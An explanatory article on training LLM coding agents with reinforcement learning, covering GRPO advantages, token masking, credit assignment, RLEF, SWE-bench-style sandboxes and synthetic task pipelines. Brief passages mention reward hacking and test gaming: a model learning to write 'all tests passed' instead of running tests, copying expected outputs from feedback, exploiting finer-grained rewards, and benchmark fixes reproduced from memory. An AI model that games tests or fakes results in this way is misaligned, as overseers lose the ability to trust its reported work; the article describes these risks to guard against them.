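Here s is the prompt, a is an answer, R is the answer's reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives that answer. ∇ is the change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over many sampled answers. The baseline, b, is roughly the expected reward on this prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the gap.

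The baseline makes the estimate of the update much less noisy without changing its direction on average. Le and colleagues used as their baseline the reward for the program their model would write if it always chose the most likely next token. When they removed it, the share of problems solved fell from 2.20 to 1.36 per cent.

PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network called a value model or critic. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes up a great deal of memory, and it has to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation,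 a measure of how much the rewards vary:

A = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The result, A, is the attempt's advantage, and it takes the place of R − b in the policy gradient.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix the averaging function, and two pass both unit tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failing attempt has one of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero apart from rounding.

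The advantages depend on how many of the eight attempts pass:

| Attempts that pass | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the first and last rows, no attempt beats the average, so the model learns nothing. The formula would divide zero by zero there, so programmers add a tiny number to the standard deviation. As the rows for one pass and seven passes show, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, a side effect described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

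*OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also varies with group size and with how one calculates the standard deviation. Some statistical software divides by seven rather than eight when averaging the squared differences, which would change the advantages in the example to about +1.62 and −0.54.

Two further terms in GRPO keep the model from changing too quickly. One penalises drift from a reference version of the model, much like the penalty in InstructGPT. The other is clipping, a limit taken from PPO. If the limit is 20 per cent, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the model generated the attempt, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a failed attempt once it falls to 0.8 times that value.

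### The same arithmetic for a hundred tool calls

In the forty-file version of the task, the model makes eight attempts, each a trajectory with perhaps a hundred tool calls. Two of the eight end with all tests passing. The mean reward is still 0.25, the standard deviation 0.433, and the advantages +1.73 and −0.58, because the advantage formula has no term for the number of turns.

Researchers use GRPO's formula unchanged for some long episodes. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to trajectories in which a model uses tools to solve mathematics problems. But in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) at Apple used a modified form of GRPO to train agents that operate phone apps, call tools and write code, in episodes that last tens of steps and end in a single reward.

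The number of tokens does matter in one part of the calculation. As first published, GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt before averaging over the group, so long failures get a weaker penalty per token than short ones. A failed attempt of 1,000 tokens spreads its −0.58 over 1,000 tokens, while one of 10,000 tokens spreads the same amount over 10,000. According to *OR Else*, later research found that GRPO can favour longer and longer answers for reasons like this and proposed a correction. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most RL software libraries now average over all the tokens in the group at once, which gives every token equal weight. Both versions also work with single answers, but the choice between them matters more as episodes get longer.

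### What a longer episode changes

In single-turn training, the model's output doesn't affect any later input. R1-Zero could write "wait" and recheck its reasoning, but if it misjudged what a program would print, it got no error message to correct it. Once a model can call tools, each result enters its context, the text its next output depends on. If it opens the wrong file, it has to continue with that file in its context.

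The trajectory now contains text that the model did not write, and training should not treat that text as the model's own. The reason follows from the policy gradient. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of factors:

P(trajectory) = π(first action | prompt) × P(first result | first action) × π(second action | everything so far) × …

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the results depend on the test suite or the file system, not on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero and only the terms for the model's own outputs remain in the update.

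Engineers implement this with a mask, a list with a 1 for every token the model generated and a 0 for every other token. The loss counts only the tokens marked 1. Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would also make the model more likely to generate the test results and file contents that appeared in it. The model could then learn to write "all tests passed" itself instead of running the tests. Masked text still influences training, because the model's later actions depend on it.

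Single-turn training also needs a mask, because the model did not write the prompt. That mask has zeros for the prompt followed by ones for the answer, whereas in multi-turn training blocks of zeros and ones alternate. The code that prepares episodes has to change to produce this pattern, but the update rule may not need to.

Assigning credit to individual calls is harder. GRPO usually gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If one of the successful attempts opened an irrelevant file on its thirtieth call, that call gets +1.73, the same as the call that fixed the fault. If a failed attempt found the right file and then made a typing error, the search and the error both get −0.58. Over many attempts, useless calls should appear in both successes and failures, so their effects roughly cancel. Episodes with more calls are likely to need more attempts for this to happen.

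One remedy is to score each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO in which a trained model scores every reasoning step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. Other researchers have tried estimating an advantage for each turn of an agent's trajectory. Zhang and colleagues still consider the problem of assigning credit to individual tool calls "largely unsolved", and warn that finer rewards can punish useful exploration or give the model new scores to exploit.

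Longer episodes also make success rarer, which leaves less to learn from. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it would succeed on about 12 per cent of attempts. With 50 steps, it would succeed on about 0.5 per cent, and roughly 96 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain no success at all. Real agents can often undo a mistake, so these figures are too pessimistic, but the same effect makes a single reward at the end work less well as episodes get longer.

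Szot and colleagues measured this limit in a multi-turn coding environment. Their starting model solved 69 per cent of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best existing RL method they tried reached a success rate of 64 per cent and got no useful signal from the remaining hard problems. They then had the model write a short strategy before each action, sampled the strategy more randomly than the rest of the output, and sometimes showed the model strategies that had failed earlier. This raised the success rate to 73 per cent, so the trained model was solving some problems that the starting model never had. The limit is not specific to agents, since earlier studies had found that RL mostly refines existing abilities in single-answer reasoning too.

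### A formal definition of agentic training

Zhang and colleagues base a definition on these differences. They describe both kinds of training as decision processes, using the standard RL terms state, action and reward.

| | Single-answer RL | Agentic RL |
|---|---|---|
| State | one prompt, after which the episode ends | a situation that changes from turn to turn |
| What the model observes | the whole state | part of the state |
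| Actions | text | text, and operations such as tool calls |
| What follows an action | the end of the episode, with certainty | a new state, which may be uncertain |
| Reward | one score for the answer | a score for completing the task, possibly with others for progress |
| Horizon | T = 1 | T > 1 |

Zhang and colleagues call the left-hand column "preference-based" fine-tuning, but they also place R1's rule-based rewards there. The right-hand column describes a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means the model has to act without seeing everything that matters. For instance, the bug fixer knows what is in the files it has opened, but not what is in the other thirty or so.

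The two kinds of training have different objectives. For a single answer, the goal is to maximize the expected reward of that answer:

J = E[r(a)]

For an agent, it is to maximize the expected total reward over the trajectory:

J = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.91 on the tenth turn and about 0.37 on the hundredth, so discounting favors finishing quickly.

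If T is 1, the sum has only one term and γ⁰ is 1, so the second objective becomes the first. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the boundary between a horizon of one and a horizon of two. That seems precise enough for an engineer to apply.

### Tokens, turns and whole episodes

The horizon depends on what one counts as an action. Le and colleagues defined an action as the prediction of a single token and ended the episode when the model produced an end-of-text marker. By that count, a 500-token program takes 500 steps, and a long answer from R1-Zero takes tens of thousands. One can also count an entire trajectory, with all its tool calls, as one action that earns one reward. GRPO does much the same when it gives a whole trajectory a single advantage.

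DeepSeek has published its GRPO algorithm in two forms. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* adds up terms for individual tokens, each with its own ratio of new to old probability, while the one in *DeepSeek-R1* uses a single ratio for the entire output. The form can affect how well training works. In *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO with GSPO, a later algorithm that calculates one ratio per sequence, and credit GSPO with more stable training. These choices don't affect whether the model can use a tool.

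Assigning credit is a problem even within a single answer. One misplaced space can stop an otherwise correct Python program from running. Le and colleagues therefore trained a critic to estimate how much each token contributed to the test result. With the critic, their model solved 2.20 per cent of the APPS problems, compared with 1.62 per cent when every token received equal credit and 1.64 per cent under a simple rule that gave later tokens less credit.

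Partial observation doesn't reliably distinguish agentic RL from single-turn RL either. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models to repair their own programs over several turns. They classed the process as partially observable because some of the tests that decided the reward were hidden from the model. The tests in APPS are also hidden, so by the same reasoning CodeRL's single answers were partially observable. The discount factor doesn't separate the two kinds of training either. Zhang and colleagues require it to be strictly less than 1 in agentic RL, but Gehring and colleagues set it to exactly 1 even though their training took place over several turns.

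Whichever unit one chooses, single-answer and multi-step tasks differ in where the next state comes from. When R1-Zero adds a token to its answer, the next state is the old text plus that token, but when a model runs a test suite, the next state also contains a result from outside the model. An engineer can check for this by looking in a trajectory for outside text between the model's first output and its last. Counting turns rather than tokens measures the same thing, and by that count CodeRL and R1-Zero have a horizon of one.

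### RLEF: three attempts with test results in between

RLEF (reinforcement learning from execution feedback) is a simple example of training over more than one step. Gehring and colleagues at Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the company's Llama 3.1 model on problems from CodeContests, a benchmark drawn from programming competitions. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, so they needed no further supervised training.

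Each problem comes with two sets of tests, one public and one private. The model reads the problem and writes a program, and the software runs it on the public tests. If the program fails any, the software adds a message to the conversation that lists the failed inputs, with the expected and actual outputs or the error, and asks the model to try again. The episode ends when a program passes the public tests or the model has made three attempts. The private tests then help determine the reward. The model never sees them, so it can't earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

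The rewards were:

- +1 at the end of the episode if the final program passed all public and private tests
- −1 at the end if it failed any test
- −0.2 for any response that did not contain valid code

The researchers added the last penalty because in early experiments the models sometimes produced invalid code in their first or second response. As in InstructGPT, they also penalized the models for drifting from the original model.

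In one of their example episodes, the problem gives a range of whole numbers and asks for the largest remainder that can result from dividing one number in the range by another that is no larger. For the range 8 to 26, the answer is 12, because 26 divided by 14 leaves 12. The trained 70-billion-parameter model first wrote a program that printed 13, and the feedback showed this next to the correct answer, 12. Its second program tried every possible divisor in turn, and the feedback was that it took too long to run. The third program worked out the best divisor directly and passed all the tests.

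The researchers used PPO rather than GRPO. The policy acted token by token, but the value model made only one prediction per turn, so every token in a response had the same advantage. This combination worked best in their early experiments. When the value model made a prediction for every token instead, the smaller model's score on the test set fell from 16.0 to 13.7 per cent.

RLEF raised the larger model's score on the 165 test problems from 27.5 to 40.1 per cent, although two passages in the paper give the final figure as 38.0. The smaller model's score rose from 10.5 to 16.0 per cent. To find out how much of the gain came from the extra turns, the researchers also trained both models with RL on single answers. They then gave every model a single-turn test, in which it wrote three independent answers, and a multi-turn test, in which it had three attempts with feedback after each failure.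 The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | 8B, single-turn test | 8B, multi-turn test | 70B, single-turn test | 70B, multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.6 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| RL on single answers | 9.9 | 10.9 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| RLEF | 9.5 | 16.0 | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before RLEF, feedback added less than two points to the larger model's score and slightly lowered the smaller one's. GPT-4o also did slightly worse with feedback (24.3 per cent) than with three independent answers (25.3 per cent). Before RLEF, the Llama models often resubmitted the same program, even when the feedback included the error. After RLEF, the larger model scored almost ten points higher with feedback than without it.

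Single-answer RL nevertheless raised the larger model's multi-turn score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.6 for RLEF. The smaller model gained only 0.4 points. Gehring and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's existing, if weak, ability to work over several turns.

A model could raise its multi-turn score without using the feedback, simply by learning to make its three guesses more varied. To test this, the researchers replaced the real messages with feedback on a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer errors and were less likely to end a single episode with a correct program. The drop in single-episode success was larger when the researchers allowed more turns. But the chance of at least one success in ten episodes fell only slightly, because the models still produced a variety of plausible programs, some of which worked. RLEF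 had therefore taught the models both to vary their attempts and to respond to the specific errors they were shown.

Feedback during training mattered as well. When the researchers asked the smaller model for two more attempts without telling it what had gone wrong, RL brought its test set score to only 10.9 per cent, the same as training on single answers.

Imitation did not produce the same skill. The researchers collected 313,639 successful trajectories from the larger Llama model and fine-tuned both models on the final, correct responses. Neither model improved on the test set, where the larger scored 27.2 per cent and the smaller 10.0 per cent. RL had added little to imitation in WebGPT, but in RLEF, multi-turn RL clearly produced the ability to act on results.

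The skill also carried over to other problems. With feedback, the larger model's score rose from 75.0 to 80.4 per cent on an extended version of HumanEval and from 70.2 to 72.2 per cent on another set of basic programming tasks. The trained models benefited from more than three attempts, and for a fixed total number of attempts they did best with five per episode.

RLEF fits the main parts of the survey's definition of agentic RL. It has a horizon of up to three steps, outside results enter the model's context, and an early action affects what the model sees later. Gehring and colleagues presented the method as a step towards agents that work with little human oversight.

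Yet a model trained with RLEF makes few of the decisions that people usually associate with an agent. Feedback arrives automatically after every failed attempt, and the model cannot choose a tool, look anything up, run its own tests or decide that it has finished. By the definitions in Anthropic's guide for developers, this is closer to a workflow than an agent, because a programmer fixed the sequence of steps in advance. WebGPT had far more freedom three years earlier, since it chose whether to search, click, scroll or stop. RLEF is also limited to improving one program for one problem, and the paper leaves to later research the larger tasks that a model would have to break into parts.

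A small change would remove much of this difference. If the software stopped running the public tests automatically and the model had to request them with a tool call, the model would decide when to test and when to submit. That would make it an agent in the product sense. The reward, the mask and the policy gradient could all stay the same.

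## How are software agents trained in sandboxes?

In RLEF, a program decided when to run the tests. Researchers who train software agents let the model decide that, along with which files to open, what to change and when to stop. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training process in detail. The researchers, working at the cloud computing company Nebius, also published an example of the tasks they used.

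### One task from bug report to update

The example comes from DeepChem, an open-source Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had created a dataset with ten rows, removed the first row and saved the result, but the library still reported ten rows. DeepChem's developers fixed the bug by adding one line to a file of more than 2,000 lines. They also wrote a test that repeats the user's steps and checks that the library reports nine rows.

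An episode based on this bug has six steps:

1. **Setup.** The sandbox is a container that holds DeepChem as it was before the fix. The model's prompt contains the bug report and a description of the tools, but not the developers' fix or their new test.
2. **Reading.** In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and one command. It can list and search files with ordinary shell commands, and it has special commands for opening a file and moving around in it. A sensible start is to search for `get_shape`, the function that returns the wrong answer.
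3. **Editing and testing.** The model replaces lines in the file. The prompt advises it to write a short script that reproduces the error and to run the script again after the change. It may run the project's existing tests but must not modify them.
4. **Submission.** The model issues the command `submit`, which ends the episode. The software collects the changes into a patch, a list of the lines added and removed.
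5. **Grading.** The software adds the hidden test to the project and runs it. The attempt earns 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. The patch doesn't have to match the developers' fix.
6. **Update.** The model makes ten attempts at the task, each in its own container. Training then compares their rewards and updates the weights.

Golubev and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward of any attempt that took more than ten turns:

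penalty = (turns − 10) / (maximum turns − 10)

With a maximum of 40 turns, a success that takes 25 turns earns 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A success on the fortieth turn earns 0, the same as a quick failure, and a failure that uses all 40 turns earns −1. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips attempts with an advantage of zero and gives every token equal weight. DAPO also lets a token's probability rise further than it can fall before clipping applies.

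### SWE-bench and why its best-known version lost its value

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced this format in 2023 with SWE-bench, a benchmark for testing models rather than training them. Each task comes from the public history of a GitHub project and pairs an issue (a bug report or request) with the pull request (a proposed change) that resolved it. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the developers' fix and pass after it, so they show whether a patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether a patch has broken something else. The DeepChem task has one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests.

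The benchmark's format also works for training because each task includes everything needed for an episode. Researchers gathered similar tasks from other projects and used the test results as a reward. They tried to avoid training on the projects in the benchmark to keep it fair.

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had checked by hand. It became the standard measure of coding agents, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, OpenAI had found evidence that leading models could produce the reference fixes from memory. The fixes come from public repositories, so they can easily end up in pretraining data. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives a second reason, that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected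 correct solutions. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang, Pradel and Liu also documented incorrect patches that passed SWE-bench tests.

Cursor's researchers also complained that SWE-bench Verified barely separated models that differed more on broader tests. For instance, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9. They also considered the tasks too small. The median fix in SWE-bench Verified and a related multilingual benchmark changed 7 to 10 lines, compared with 181 lines in a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' work.

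Most results from 2024 and 2025 use SWE-bench Verified, so they don't reliably show which model was better. Comparing one model before and after training is more reliable because its pretraining data is the same both times, though training might still make memorized fixes easier to produce.

### Recipes from 2024 and 2025

SWE-Gym, released in December 2024, was an early collection of tasks for training software agents. Its creators fine-tuned a model to imitate trajectories from stronger models. The setup included repositories, tests and tool calls over many turns, but the model learned from examples rather than from rewards for its own attempts. Golubev and colleagues compared the result with later work, including *DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the research group Agentica. The table shows part of their comparison, giving the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in one attempt.

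| Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 32 billion parameters | imitation of stronger models | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32 billion | imitation of stronger models | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| SkyRL-Agent, 14 billion | RL | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| Nebius, 72 billion | imitation of its own successes, then RL | 11.4 | 39.0 |
| DeepSWE, 32 billion | RL | 23.0 | 42.2 |

SWE-agent-LM, which was trained by imitation, performed about as well as the two best RL-trained models. At this scale, RL's clearest advantage was that it didn't need a stronger model to copy.

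Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python repositories and kept 7,249. They dropped tasks with unclear descriptions, tasks that required large changes, and tasks whose tests could be passed only by guessing a name that wasn't in the issue. They also ran the tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results, because these would have made the reward partly random.

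Their starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, often wrote commands that the scaffold couldn't parse, or several commands in one turn. GPT-3 had similar trouble with WebGPT's browser, and the fix was much the same. The researchers let the model attempt each task ten times with a worked example in its prompt, kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model on them, masking any turn that had caused a formatting error. This step alone raised the score from 11.4 to 20.5 per cent.

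RL followed in two stages. The first allowed up to 40 turns and 65,000 tokens of context, and raised the score to 35.7 per cent. The second doubled both limits, used 2,028 harder tasks, and raised the score to 39.0 per cent. On newer tasks from outside the training set, the first stage brought similar gains, but the second changed the scores by no more than their margin of error. The longer episodes may therefore have added little general skill.

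Together AI and Agentica skipped the imitation step and applied RL directly to Qwen3-32B, training it on about 4,500 tasks for six days on 64 GPUs. An attempt received a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. The model's score rose from 23 to 42.2 per cent, or to 59 per cent when other programs chose the best of 16 attempts. The team also tried RL on versions of the model that had first imitated Anthropic's Claude, but these did not improve after 100 rounds of training. Two other sets of tasks, including SWE-Gym, worked less well because the model too often failed every attempt at a task.

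"RL only" refers just to the training that the DeepSWE team added. Before that training, Qwen3-32B could already reason at length before answering, and it solved almost a quarter of the benchmark's tasks. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solved about a ninth. Both models were therefore already agents in the product sense, though poor ones, before anyone rewarded them for fixing a repository.

Some evidence suggests that this training helps a model solve new problems as well as making it more reliable on those it could already solve. The share of tasks that the Nebius model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0 per cent after imitation to 58.4 per cent after RL. Cursor's researchers found that Composer 2's average score and its best result from several attempts both rose during RL. Neither experiment rules out that the model would have found the same solutions before RL with many more attempts.

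### Agent training spread over several stages

Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, have included agent data in more than one stage of training. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, beginning with mid-training on real software engineering data and synthetic agent trajectories and ending with agentic RL. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes RL for web search and for coding tasks built from GitHub issues and pull requests.

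Its successor, described in *GLM-5* (2026), went through a longer sequence:

- mid-training on data that included about 160 billion tokens of GitHub issues and pull requests, as well as synthetic agent trajectories
- supervised fine-tuning on conversations, reasoning and agent trajectories
- RL for reasoning, in mathematics, science, code and problems that require external tools
- RL for agents, in software engineering, command-line work and web search
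- RL for general quality, such as accuracy and style
- a final stage in which the model learned from its own earlier versions, to recover skills it had lost along the way

During supervised fine-tuning, Z.ai's researchers left mistakes in the trajectories but masked them from the loss, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

The boundary between GLM-5's reasoning and agent RL stages does not match the definition that Zhang, Geng and colleagues proposed. GLM-5's developers placed tool-assisted problems in the reasoning stage, even though a model that calls a tool, reads the result and continues has a horizon of more than one. Their training software, slime, used the same optimization system for single-turn answers and long agent trajectories. Each type of task had its own program for running episodes and computing rewards, and those programs contained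 most of what was specific to agents.

The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which coding, tool use and search share one training objective, but each has its own environments and its own evidence for assigning rewards. The tool-use tasks simulate more than 150 kinds of online service.

### Running thousands of sandboxes

Longer episodes make running the computers around the model a much larger part of the work. In each round of DeepSWE's training, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, so the team needed 512 containers at once. Together with other experiments, the training used thousands of containers, which crashed Docker, the software that ran them. The team switched to Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across many machines, and stored copies of the repositories on local disks so that new containers would start quickly.

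A single sandbox can run on few resources. Golubev and colleagues gave each one half a processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory. But running many of them takes enough resources that *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) described dependence on containers as a barrier for researchers without the infrastructure to support them. Larger developers built their own systems. The one in *Kimi-Dev* (2025) could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, and by October 2026 *Sandman* (2026) had presented a dedicated sandbox service for agentic RL.

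Cursor reported the largest numbers of sandboxes, running hundreds of thousands at a time for its first Composer model in 2025. For Composer 2, each sandbox was a complete virtual machine with a browser and a graphical display, and each cluster could start more than 500 of them per second. The system could also save a running machine's files and memory, so a long episode could survive a hardware failure. Because the machines ran untrusted code, a separate service controlled their internet traffic.

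### Episodes that finish at different times

In a talk on the AI Engineer website, a speaker from Cursor said that one episode could use hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens and hundreds of tool calls, while another needed far fewer. Golubev and colleagues waited for every episode in a round to finish before they updated the weights. This kept the calculation simple, but expensive GPUs sat idle until the slowest episode finished.

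GLM-5's developers used asynchronous training. One set of GPUs generated trajectories continuously while another updated the weights and periodically sent the new version to the first. This saves time, but an episode may begin under one version of the model and end under a later one.

That creates a problem for the policy gradient, which assumes the attempts came from the policy it is updating. GLM-5's developers corrected for this by recording the probability of each token when the model generated it, then calculating

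ratio = probability of the token now / probability when generated

If the ratio was close to 1, they used it to adjust the token's weight in the update; otherwise, they left the token out. They also discarded any trajectory whose oldest part came from a model version too many updates behind. Cursor instead tried to keep the gap small by sending new weights to the model mid-episode. Each update changed the weights so little that the compressed difference was only a few gigabytes, even for a model with a trillion parameters.

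Even a small mismatch between the recorded token probabilities and how tokens are chosen can greatly reduce performance. Midway through training a model, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the program that generated its text. The new version excluded some unlikely tokens by default. This improved scores at first, but the recorded probabilities no longer described how the program chose tokens, and performance fell after 5 to 10 rounds. It recovered once they turned the new setting off.

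Another mismatch comes from converting tokens to text and back. A word can be split into tokens in more than one way, so the training program may divide a trajectory differently from the model that produced it. The mask and the advantages can then be applied to the wrong tokens. GLM-5's developers avoided this by saving the exact tokens the model generated. *Li²SAO* (2026) did the same when training coding agents in episodes of up to 300 turns and one hour.

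### Working beyond the context window

The commands and results from a 300-turn episode may not fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The scaffold in *Li²SAO* compressed older parts of the conversation to stay within 128,000 tokens.

Cursor trained Composer 2 to summarize its own work when its context fills up, then continue from the summary. On hard tasks, it often does this several times. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including those in the summaries. If a summary leaves out the name of the faulty file and the attempt fails, training makes that kind of summary less likely. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate summarizing prompt.

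### One reward after hundreds of steps

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, illustrates the credit assignment problem with an example in which a model calls a nonexistent tool. The model receives an error message, then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the task. The mistake barely affects the reward, so RL does little to correct it.

Where the model made a mistake, Cursor added a hint, such as a list of the available tools. The hint made the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. For that turn only, training then moved the model's probabilities without the hint closer to those with it. The ordinary reward still applied to the whole trajectory.

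Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose all eight attempts at a task pass the tests, but a small length penalty leaves four with a reward of 1.00 and four with 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had passed and four had failed. Cursor and the DeepSWE team therefore left out the division.

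Sandboxes also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. GLM-5's developers excluded attempts that ended because the environment crashed. If more than half of a group's attempts remained, they repeated valid ones to fill the gaps; otherwise, they dropped the group.

Researchers disagree about whether to train on attempts that run out of time or context. The DeepSWE team masked them, so they had no effect on the weights. A model may stumble on a correct patch early and then edit unrelated files until it reaches the limit, and rewarding that attempt would reinforce the aimless edits. In the team's experiments, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward. Golubev and colleagues found that many of their overlong attempts were stuck in repetitive loops. Discarding these attempts would leave the looping unpenalized, and it could become more frequent. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit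 from masking, and it kept the overlong attempts. The best choice probably depends on why a model runs out of time or context.

### How AI agents came to build the training tasks

A task in the SWE-bench format needs a project whose programmers recorded a clear issue, a matching change and usable tests, and someone has to get the old software running again. AI developers gradually automated this work. For GLM-5, a pipeline installed each project, worked out how to run its tests and sorted the tests into the two kinds that SWE-bench uses. It produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages. AI agents also wrote thousands of command-line tasks, some based on web pages about programming.

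Tasks also have to get harder as the model improves. During RL, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working project while keeping the rest functional. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the project's existing tests determine the reward.

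CodeMidas, which Ye, Li and colleagues developed mainly at the Chinese company Xiaomi, goes further and needs only a project's source code. AI agents carry out most of the process:

1. One agent explores the project and chooses a feature whose behavior is visible from outside. It removes the feature's core code and writes a description of what the feature should do.
2. An agent runs the original code on various inputs and turns the results into tests. It then removes any requirement that the description doesn't mention, such as the exact wording of an error message.
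3. The system runs the tests in six fresh containers. They must fail in the two where the feature is missing and pass in the four that contain the original code.
4. An agent searches the container for leftover copies of the deleted code that would give away the answer.
5. Another agent makes four attempts at the task, and a reviewer checks whether the tests judged them correctly.
6. A strong model makes several attempts. The task stays in the collection only if some pass and some fail.

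The result was 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. The median solution adds or deletes 142 lines, compared with one line for the DeepChem bug. Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks, with 32 attempts at each task and a reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt. The model improved on all five outside benchmarks they tried and on CodeMidas tasks kept out of training.

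| Benchmark | Type of work | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE benchmark (unrelated to the 2025 model) | resolving issues | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| ProgramBench | building whole programs | 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line work | 63.7 | 72.2 |
| CodeMidas tasks not used in training | rebuilding features | 35.0 | 44.7 |

The ProgramBench figures are the share of programs that passed at least 95 per cent of their tests. The gains there are notable because training included no tasks that required writing a whole program from scratch.

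The quality of the tasks mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 good tasks brought the model's score on the DeepSWE benchmark to 17.6 per cent, and training on 3,000 brought it to 19.1. Training on about 8,000 tasks that had not been cleaned and filtered brought it to only 17.1. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the model scored only 0.6 points higher with the full filtered set than with the unfiltered one. The model improved a good deal even with unfiltered tasks, so the cleaning and filtering account for less than half of the improvement.

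Training also changed how the model worked. Late in training, it made an average of 40 calls to read or search files before its first edit, up from 27 early on. But its average episode on ProgramBench shortened from 155 turns to 123.

### Training inside the product

A model's performance depends on its scaffold, so developers have a reason to train it in the scaffold that customers will use. Cursor did this starting with the first model in its series. *Composer*, which introduced that model, explains that the company wanted it to be able to call any tool in Cursor's product. Cursor ran the training sandboxes on infrastructure it had built for customers' background agents. According to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026), Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 but kept its agent scaffold.

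Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor first trained the model further on next-token prediction, using mostly code, and then applied RL. A separate copy of the product's servers handled calls to tools such as code search, so the tools returned results in the same form that a customer would get. The tasks reflected common customer requests, and additional rewards covered coding style and communication. For instance, the model lost reward if it created a to-do list and left items unfinished.

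Cursor kept a few differences between training and the product. During training, it sometimes removed certain tools or checked the arguments of tool calls more strictly to encourage precise calls.

In Cursor's scaffold, Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1. But Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on that benchmark in Moonshot's own setup. Much of the apparent gain there may therefore come from Composer 2 having been trained with Cursor's tools, while Kimi K2.5 was not.

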